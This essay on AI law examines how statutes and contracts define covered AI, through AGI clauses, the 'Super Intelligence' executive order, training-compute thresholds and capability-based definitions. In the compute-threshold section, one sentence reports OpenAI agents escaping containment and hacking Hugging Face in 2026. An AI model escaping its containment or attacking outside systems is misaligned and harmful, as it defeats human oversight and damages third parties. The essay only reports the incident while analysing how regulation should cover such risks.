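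However, a date has no connection with the original clause's concern that no investor should have a commercial claim on AGI. If OpenAI builds a system in 2027 that plainly meets the charter's definition, Microsoft will keep its licence for five more years. The change made sense for both companies because it removed a dispute that neither could be sure of winning. It did less to address the original concern, but the companies had already given up most of the clause's protection in October 2025, when they extended the licence to models built after AGI.

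### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a little over four months after the AGI condition disappeared. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On September 6, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the two statements, points out that Huang's claim came between a sentence about the Nvidia hardware used to train Astra and one about the 400,000 additional processors on the way.

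Neither statement changed anyone's legal position. Under the October 2025 terms, lawyers might have had to argue whether a president's personal opinion in an interview counted as a declaration.

Brockman and Huang did not say what they meant by AGI, so the AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, looked for tests they could have used. Its paper *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with tests proposed over decades. These range from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten difficult tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. The paper concludes that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

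The results the society collected were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced math problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It did very well on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, whose designers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Nobody had tested Astra on some of the other proposed measures. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

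The society also had to decide which model's abilities to count. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had found the proof, which Astra then formalized and verified. The society treated the proof as evidence about what OpenAI was developing, but not about Astra. The internal model could count under a contract triggered "when the company achieves AGI", but not under one triggered "when the company releases AGI".

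AI researchers disagreed too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived years earlier, "when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thought a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the field, had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster.

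Musser observes that the leading companies now want to erase the boundary between machines and people, which reverses the AI effect. They may want this because they stand to gain from it. Announcing AGI helps a company attract customers and investors, and under the old contract it could have saved OpenAI money. If a law imposed heavy duties on any developer of AGI, their executives would have good reason to emphasize the 41.4% instead.

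### Two attempts to measure AGI

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating how many things a system can do with how well it does them. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models could attempt almost anything but did it badly.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a grid from these two dimensions in *Levels of AGI*. A system is either narrow or general, and its performance falls into one of five levels above "no AI":

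- Emerging systems equal an unskilled person or do somewhat better.
- Competent systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert systems reach the 90th percentile.
- Virtuoso systems reach the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman systems outperform everyone.

"Skilled" limits the comparison to people who have at least some of the skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who can write English. Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue and AlphaGo as virtuoso but narrow. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging, and thought that no general system had yet reached the competent level. They define artificial superintelligence as a general system at the superhuman level.

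The grid explains how Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel can look at similar machines and disagree about whether AGI exists, because Agüera y Arcas asks for generality and Goertzel also wants high performance. It would also have avoided a weakness of the $100 billion test, under which slow sales or a legal obstacle could delay a finding of AGI, because Morris and colleagues count what a system can do whether or not anyone has deployed it.

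The grid is unfinished as a basis for a legal threshold. A general system has to reach its level on most tasks, but the grid has no fixed list of tasks and no method for sampling them. The drafter of a law would also have to name the level. A duty triggered by "AGI" alone could apply to the chatbots of 2023 if a court accepted the "emerging" level, but to no system that existed then if the court required the "competent" level.

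*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes a score to measure this. The score covers ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from about a century of test results: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for 10%, so a system that matches a well-educated adult in all ten scores 100%.

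OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience as a person does.

This method shows where a system falls short, which a bare announcement of AGI does not. But the total gives every ability equal weight, and it is hard to see why hearing should matter as much as reasoning. The theory behind the ten abilities is also based on how test scores vary from person to person. People who are good at one kind of reasoning tend to be good at related kinds, but machines may not share this pattern.

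The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. Since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, the systems that made the discoveries of late 2026 could earn no more points for them. A model could therefore surpass every living mathematician and still fall short of the AGI threshold because it processes audio poorly. A model with perfect scores in everything except storing memories would get 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a person with amnesia. If a law set its threshold at 100%, a developer could stay below it by selling the model with its long-term memory switched off, even though the model might still be able to help someone make a weapon.

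### The order that renamed AI

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on September 29, 2026 (The White House, 2026). It directs federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers, as far as the law permits.

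Trump had suggested the name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six technology leaders, including Brockman and Huang, also signed a page of the document.

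"Superintelligence" was already a term of art before Trump signed the order, according to Croxton (2026) in *'Super Intelligence'*. It typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. One technology executive whom Giella interviewed defined it as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field.

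The order's definition clause is far broader, defining super intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already calls artificial intelligence. That section covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*). It does not require the system to match human performance at any task. Trump's January 2025 order on American leadership in AI used the same section to define "AI" (Federal Register, 2025), so the two orders use different names for the same set of systems.

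The new order leaves the wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged, but it begins a process that could change the law. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until November 28, to submit proposed legislation that would define super intelligence and possibly change the statutory definition of AI. No draft appears to have become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one without publishing it. Giella's article of December 6 still explains super intelligence using the borrowed clause.

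Agencies have followed the order unevenly. The State Department calls one of its programmes a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

### Does the name matter if the definition stays the same?

The main objection to the new name is that it removes a distinct term for the most powerful AI. Previously, most people would have understood "superintelligence" to mean something more powerful than AI or AGI. If a spam filter is also "super intelligence", anyone who wants special rules for machines that surpass humanity has to find another word or explain the difference each time. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, a term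 that would also cover spam filters as the executive branch uses it.

Representative Ted Lieu of California wants to keep the older meaning. He predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that was close to or had reached "the high bar of super intelligence". If he is right, Congress and the executive branch will use the same term for very different sets of systems.

Lawyers who analysed the order emphasize that a term's legal effect depends on the clause that defines it. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order changes federal terminology without changing which technologies federal law covers. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, likewise calls the immediate change linguistic. Congress could still regulate machines that surpass humanity, either by defining "superintelligence" in its own way for a particular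 statute or by describing the machines without using the word.

This reply is convincing for laws that define their terms, but many documents don't define them. Dickey expects organizations to encounter "SI" in federal papers while their contracts, internal policies and supplier questionnaires still use "AI", and warns that the two terms may not always mean the same thing. A company might promise extra precautions "before developing superintelligence" in a policy that doesn't define the term. The reply would also need revising if Congress adopted a new statutory definition. If the new definition covered fewer systems than section 9401(3), any law that relies on that section would also cover fewer systems, even though its own text had not changed.

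### One rule under two meanings

A rule might prohibit anyone from releasing a "superintelligence" without a licence but not define the term. In research, the term usually means a system that surpasses the best people in virtually every field.

| System | Needs a licence under the research meaning? | Needs a licence under the order's meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam filter | No | Yes |
| Chess program that beats every human | No, because it is narrow | Probably |
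| GPT-6 Astra | Probably not, though some would dispute it | Yes |
| System that outperforms the best experts in almost everything | Yes | Yes |

Under the research meaning, the rule might not apply to any current system. It would also be hard to enforce for systems close to the threshold, because "virtually every field" has many of the same problems as "most economically valuable work". A developer whose system had surpassed every mathematician and programmer could argue that the rule didn't cover it because it still wrote mediocre novels.

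The order's definition is easier to apply but covers almost the whole software industry. A licensing office could not examine every spam filter, so it would probably exempt most products. The list of exemptions would then determine who needed a licence, and officials could change that list with much less attention than they would attract by changing the rule itself.

The difference is even greater for a rule triggered by an event. Suppose a law required companies to stop training larger models "once superintelligence exists". Under the research meaning, the duty would begin in the future, and people would argue about when. Under the order's meaning, it would begin as soon as the law took effect, because that meaning covers spam filters, which have existed for decades.

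The meaning would depend on where the rule appeared. US courts usually give an undefined word in a statute its ordinary meaning, and the order covers only non-statutory documents, so the maker of a spam filter would probably win. The maker's case would be weaker if the rule were a condition in a federal grant written after September 29, because by then the agency officially called all AI "Super Intelligence". The spelling might also matter. Giella notes that the industry usually writes the term as one word, while Trump uses two capitalized words, so a lawyer could argue that the two spellings differ in meaning and therefore in who needs a licence. A drafter could avoid this argument by writing the condition into the rule, such as requiring a licence for any system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults on a published list of tasks.

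## Training-compute thresholds and why a fixed number changes its meaning

A rule that applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations avoids the argument over what "superintelligence" means, because people who disagree about the definition can still agree on a number. But developers keep finding ways to produce the same abilities with less computation, so the number corresponds to a higher level of ability each year. A model with abilities that lawmakers meant to cover can therefore fall below the threshold even if the text of the rule stays the same.

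### How to estimate training compute

A common estimate uses one formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations (one multiplication and one addition), and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

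Meta published both inputs for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The model's training compute is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half of California's 10^26.

Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold.

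The other method starts from the hardware. If 16,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 70 days, they perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can make this estimate without knowing anything about the model.

### The compute lines in law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce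 such risks and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 leaves developers no presumption to rebut, because any foundation model whose training took over 10^26 operations, whether on whole numbers or decimals, counts as a frontier model. The National Law Review explains that anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

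New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

The figure of 10^26 came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above it, and the results of their safety tests, to the federal government. No publicly known model had used that much computation. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought that the same amount of computation was more dangerous when applied to biology than to ordinary text.

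| Rule | Compute line | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |

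### How fast the numbers drift

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast it falls. They first combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's position on the scale depends on its compute and on the quality of its algorithms:

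capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is how good the methods are. The estimate of k comes from comparing small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of the same generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year a developer needs only about a sixth of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability.

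If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. The requirement will fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6).

The rate is very uncertain, mostly because the three Llama generations gave different values of k. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. Their central estimate was higher, at ninefold a year, when they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models.

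Another way to measure the fall in compute needed for a given ability is to take one that some model already has and see how quickly later models reach it with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, calls this "catch-up" progress. It forecasts that the compute needed will fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. On LessWrong, where the paper also appeared, a commenter objected that a few models drove the result, notably the largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3. The commenter argued that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less.

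The objection is a good reason not to treat 20 as the general speed of research. It matters less for a legal threshold, because a regulator wants to know when a smaller developer can match an existing model, whether or not the first developer wasted compute. The commenter accepted that models that came after a wasteful one would be much more efficient.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year for an ability that took 10^26 | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
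|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of Ho and colleagues' range) | 10^26 | Never |
| 2× (bottom of MIRI's range) | 5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 9× (their estimate for the best algorithms) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 13 months |
| 20× (MIRI's expectation) | 5 × 10^24 | 9 months |
| 50× (top of Ho and colleagues' range) | 2 × 10^24 | 7 months |

Even if training efficiency only doubled each year, which is slow by these estimates, the compute needed for a given ability would fall from California's threshold to the EU's in less than three and a half years. A legislature can easily take that long to amend a statute.

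The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much less compute the same capabilities require after the about 3.1 years between Biden's order and December 2026. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 now needs about 4 × 10^23, some 250 times less. If it falls threefold a year, the model needs 3.3 × 10^24, which is still below the EU's threshold.

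These calculations assume that the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this, but suspected that progress might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements helped more at larger scales. Others, such as layer normalization, helped at every scale. Layer normalization keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common, so Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* classes it as independent of compute. If most future gains depend on scale, a laboratory limited to 10^24 FLOP will get less than the full sixfold improvement each year, and dangerous abilities will take longer to appear at that scale.

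The average may also be wrong for any particular danger. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and the compute needed for a given level of skill at designing a pathogen may not fall at the same rate. They also left out distilled models, which learn from another model's output and can take unusually little compute to train. Their data end in 2025, and METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, though measures of capability have not sped up as much.

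### Frontier models below 10^26

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and said that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes him as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the totals include reinforcement learning. This makes them easier to compare with SB 53's threshold, which also counts reinforcement learning.

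The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. This matters because SB 53 places some duties on the company and others on each model. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and Anthropic has enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer.

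Suppose that such a company has one model above 10^26 and releases another that took 6 × 10^25 operations.

| Duty | Does it reach the smaller model? |
|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| SB 53 report on each new frontier model | No |
| SB 53 safety framework | The company must have one, but it only has to cover models above the line |
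| SB 53 incident reports | No |
| SB 53 whistleblower protections | Partly, because they bind the company |
| New York's duties from 2027 | No, because the model is below 10^26 |

The whistleblower protections bind every frontier developer, but they mainly cover employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that arises from a frontier model. An employee who reported that the smaller model could help someone make a weapon might therefore not be protected, even though the legislature had this kind of danger in mind.

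If the company had no model above 10^26, none of the SB 53 duties in the table would apply to it, however capable its models were. The EU's duties would still apply to the model at 6 × 10^25. A frontier Claude model would fall outside the EU's presumption only if its training compute was less than a tenth of California's threshold, and "considerably less" than 10^26 does not establish that any of them was below that level.

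Exceeding the compute line does not make every incident reportable either. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason may have been unrelated to compute, since the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

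### What the count misses

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability that does not show up in pretraining loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. The evaluation settings differed between models, so small gaps in these scores mean little.

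Both the EU and California include reinforcement learning in their totals, but the usual formula does not fit it well. During this stage a model typically writes many answers, and training then favours the better ones. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If the model writes eight answers of equal length and learns from one, writing takes 16 operations for every 6 used in learning. A developer who counted only the learning would report 6 of those 22 operations, or about a quarter of the real figure. SB 53 has no rule on discarded answers. The EU's law gives more guidance, because its recitals list generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

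Fine-tuning raises the question of whose computation to count. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it to another, which uses 6 × 10^25 more on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model themselves, so neither company would qualify. By contrast, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The second company exceeds that threshold because it used as much compute as the first.

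Developers can also reuse parts of existing models, or expand a small trained model into a larger one. *Beyond Training* lists both as ways to build a frontier model while staying below a compute threshold, citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos.

With distillation, a model's total training compute depends almost entirely on the counting rule. A large "teacher" model writes text, and a small "student" model learns from it. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters. Training the student takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and writing the text takes 10^25. The student is just over the EU's threshold if a regulator counts both, but at 3% of it if only the student's training counts. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher, although the student owes much of its ability to that training. New York's legislature tried to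 close this gap in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million.

Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses after release. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training FLOP if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try many times. These attempts use little compute compared with training. A thousand attempts at a problem by the largest Llama 3.1 model, each 10,000 tokens long, would use about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the compute Meta used to train it.

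Lawmakers have a good reason to leave out the computation used to run a model. Nobody knows before release how much people will use a model, and a running total would grow with its popularity. Llama's users would together match its training compute after about 47 trillion tokens, but reaching that total would not make the model more dangerous. A rule based on the most computation a developer allows one user for one task would make more sense than one based on a total.

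SB 53 also counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Chips usually work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the advantage at 4.4 times on Nvidia's newest Rubin chips. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore perform many more operations on the same chips in the same time. The switch would push some models over the threshold even if they were no more capable.

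Regulators mostly have to rely on the total that the developer reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to verify reported figures. Cloud companies could help, since they already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software has recognized AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Chips that securely count their own operations would need 18 months to four years of development, and about four more years to become common enough for verification.

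Outsiders know little about training compute in the meantime, as the surprise at Kaplan's statement shows. Nesov had estimated that one family of Claude models used 3 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold. He now thinks it probably used less than 10^26.

### The case for counting compute anyway

Ansari gives three reasons why governments like to regulate computation. Large training runs need buildings full of machines that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and operations can be counted. Algorithms and data have these properties to a lesser degree, since anyone can copy them onto a drive.

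The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what its yearly review of the definitions must consider, including whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does very well on the first two criteria and less well on the third, though still better than "AGI", whose arrival nobody could predict or confirm. Compute is also hard to reinterpret. An executive can call the same model AGI in an interview and a tool in court, but neither description puts a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP above a 10^26 threshold.

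Critics reply that an objective measurement is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. *Beyond Training* summarizes Hooker's argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Kaplan's figures support the claim that the relationship is unstable, because models below 10^26 advanced the frontier in 2026. They do not show that compute has stopped mattering. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer with better algorithms can also use them in a larger run.

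People who agree that the number should change disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so more developers cross a fixed line each year, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU's line to 10^26 for this sort of reason. Efficiency drift is a reason to lower it. Both reasons can hold at once, because a fixed line can cover too many ordinary models while missing dangerous ones that take little compute to train.

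Which mistake is worse depends on the threshold's purpose. If a government wants to watch the few companies at the frontier, it can let old abilities fall below the threshold, and it should raise the threshold as training runs grow. But SB 53 addresses catastrophic harm, and an ability that could kill more than 50 people is, if anything, more dangerous once it becomes cheaper, because more people can afford it.

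Lowering the threshold to keep up with gains in training efficiency would soon become impractical. To cover the abilities that a model trained with 10^26 operations would have had in 2023, a regulator might have to lower it to 4 × 10^23, about a tenth of what DeepSeek-V3 used. At that level the rule would cover many harmless models, and a year later the threshold would have to fall again. Testing the first model to reach a new ability could make this less urgent, because if the ability proved harmless, the regulator would not need to cover later models that reached it with less compute. If it proved dangerous, the regulator would want to cover those models, but a fixed compute threshold would be the wrong tool for finding them.

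The problem is more serious for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposal that would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so a model of that level would still need 10^26. His reply is reasonable for 2026, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model of that level would need less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2027.

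Compute therefore works better for deciding which companies to watch than for deciding which models are dangerous. Companies at the frontier have strong reasons to keep training larger models, so each will probably still have at least one model above 10^26. Duties that depend on each model's own total, such as California's reports on new frontier models, will be the first to lose coverage. In November 2026 an expert report for the state proposed another approach, which *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as baseline safety standards for "all AI companies". These standards would also apply to a small developer with an efficient model.

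## Laws that define covered AI by what it can do

Legislators can also cover an efficient model by describing what it can do instead of how much computation its training took. In the EU's AI Act, the figure of 10^25 is only evidence that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition compares a model with other models instead of specifying a weapon or a number of deaths, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on what other companies have released.

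### A definition that follows the best models

Suppose a company releases a model in 2026 that can guide a trained biologist through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. It scores 100 on some scale of general ability, matching the best models of that year, so it has high-impact capabilities. Rivals then release models that score 130 in 2027 and 160 in 2028. The first model still scores 100 and would still give the biologist the same help, but it stops meeting the definition because it no longer matches the best models.

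The Act sets no date on which a model's classification expires, so the problem is clearest for later models. Suppose a second company releases a model in 2028 that also scores 100 and gives the same help with viruses. If its training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities, but the company can contest this by pointing to the models that score 160. More efficient training methods could also have brought the model below 10^25 operations by then, in which case the presumption would not apply.

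The definition would have the opposite effect if "the most advanced" models meant those of 2024, when the Act became law. Fairly ordinary models would already qualify, and almost every general-purpose model eventually would. The Act gives no date for the comparison, but it requires the European Commission to update the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This suggests that models should be compared with the most advanced models of the time.

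There is a reasonable case for a moving comparison. Nobody knows much about what the newest models can do, so they need the most scrutiny, and a relative definition keeps the number of regulated models small even as the field improves. People have also had time to prepare for older abilities. This argument works fairly well for a model that finds software flaws, which companies can fix, but badly for the virus. Nobody can fix the human immune system in the same way, and knowing how to make the virus is as dangerous in 2028 as it was in 2026.

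### Annex XIII and the right to object

The Commission may designate a model below the compute figure on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy that training took
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
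- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and how easily it learns new tasks
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end users

These criteria could keep an older model in scope. The Commission may designate a model whose capabilities *or impact* are equivalent to those of a high-impact model, and a model with 15,000 business customers has a large impact even if it is two generations behind. The virus model is harder to cover if it has few customers and middling scores, because no criterion directly covers whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. The list does include biological sequences as a type of input, and the Commission could use a benchmark for dangerous biology.

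A developer rebutting the presumption must send its arguments with the notification that its model has passed 10^25. It must show that, because of the model's specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so an obvious argument is that the model is far behind the best ones. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the full duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new and detailed reasons. Competitors' release of much stronger models might be one.

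The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the definition. The developer of a model above the 10^25 threshold has to show that the model is unremarkable, while for a model below it, the Commission has to find the model and make the case for including it, usually with less information than the developer has.

### Risk tiers that each company writes

Once a model is in scope, its developer must judge how dangerous it is. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to use risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", but each company sets its own, as Bello (2026) explains in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier must therefore add another.

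Two companies could follow the code and still reach different conclusions about the same model. One might start its top biological tier at models that can help a novice follow a known recipe, while the other starts it at models that can help an expert design something new. A model that can only help the novice would need the strictest precautions at the first company and ordinary ones at the second.

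This approach has spread beyond Europe. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through published safety frameworks, as SB 53 does. The main advantage of this approach is that developers know their models best, while legislators would have to write a fixed scale for dangers that scientists are still learning to measure.

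Critics object that companies are setting the standard for their own products. In September 2026 a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of hazard levels like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Federal science, health and security agencies would publish the scale within six months and specify the safeguards for each level. The nuclear comparison is helpful but a little optimistic, because inspectors can weigh the radioactive material in a building, while nobody may have thought to test for a model's most dangerous ability.

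### Three federal proposals

As of early December 2026, Congress is considering three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ more in who tests the models.

| Proposal | AI it is aimed at | Who tests | How the government would act |
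|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, in the July text | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | "The most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", in its sponsor's words | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | "Frontier models", in a sponsor's words | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

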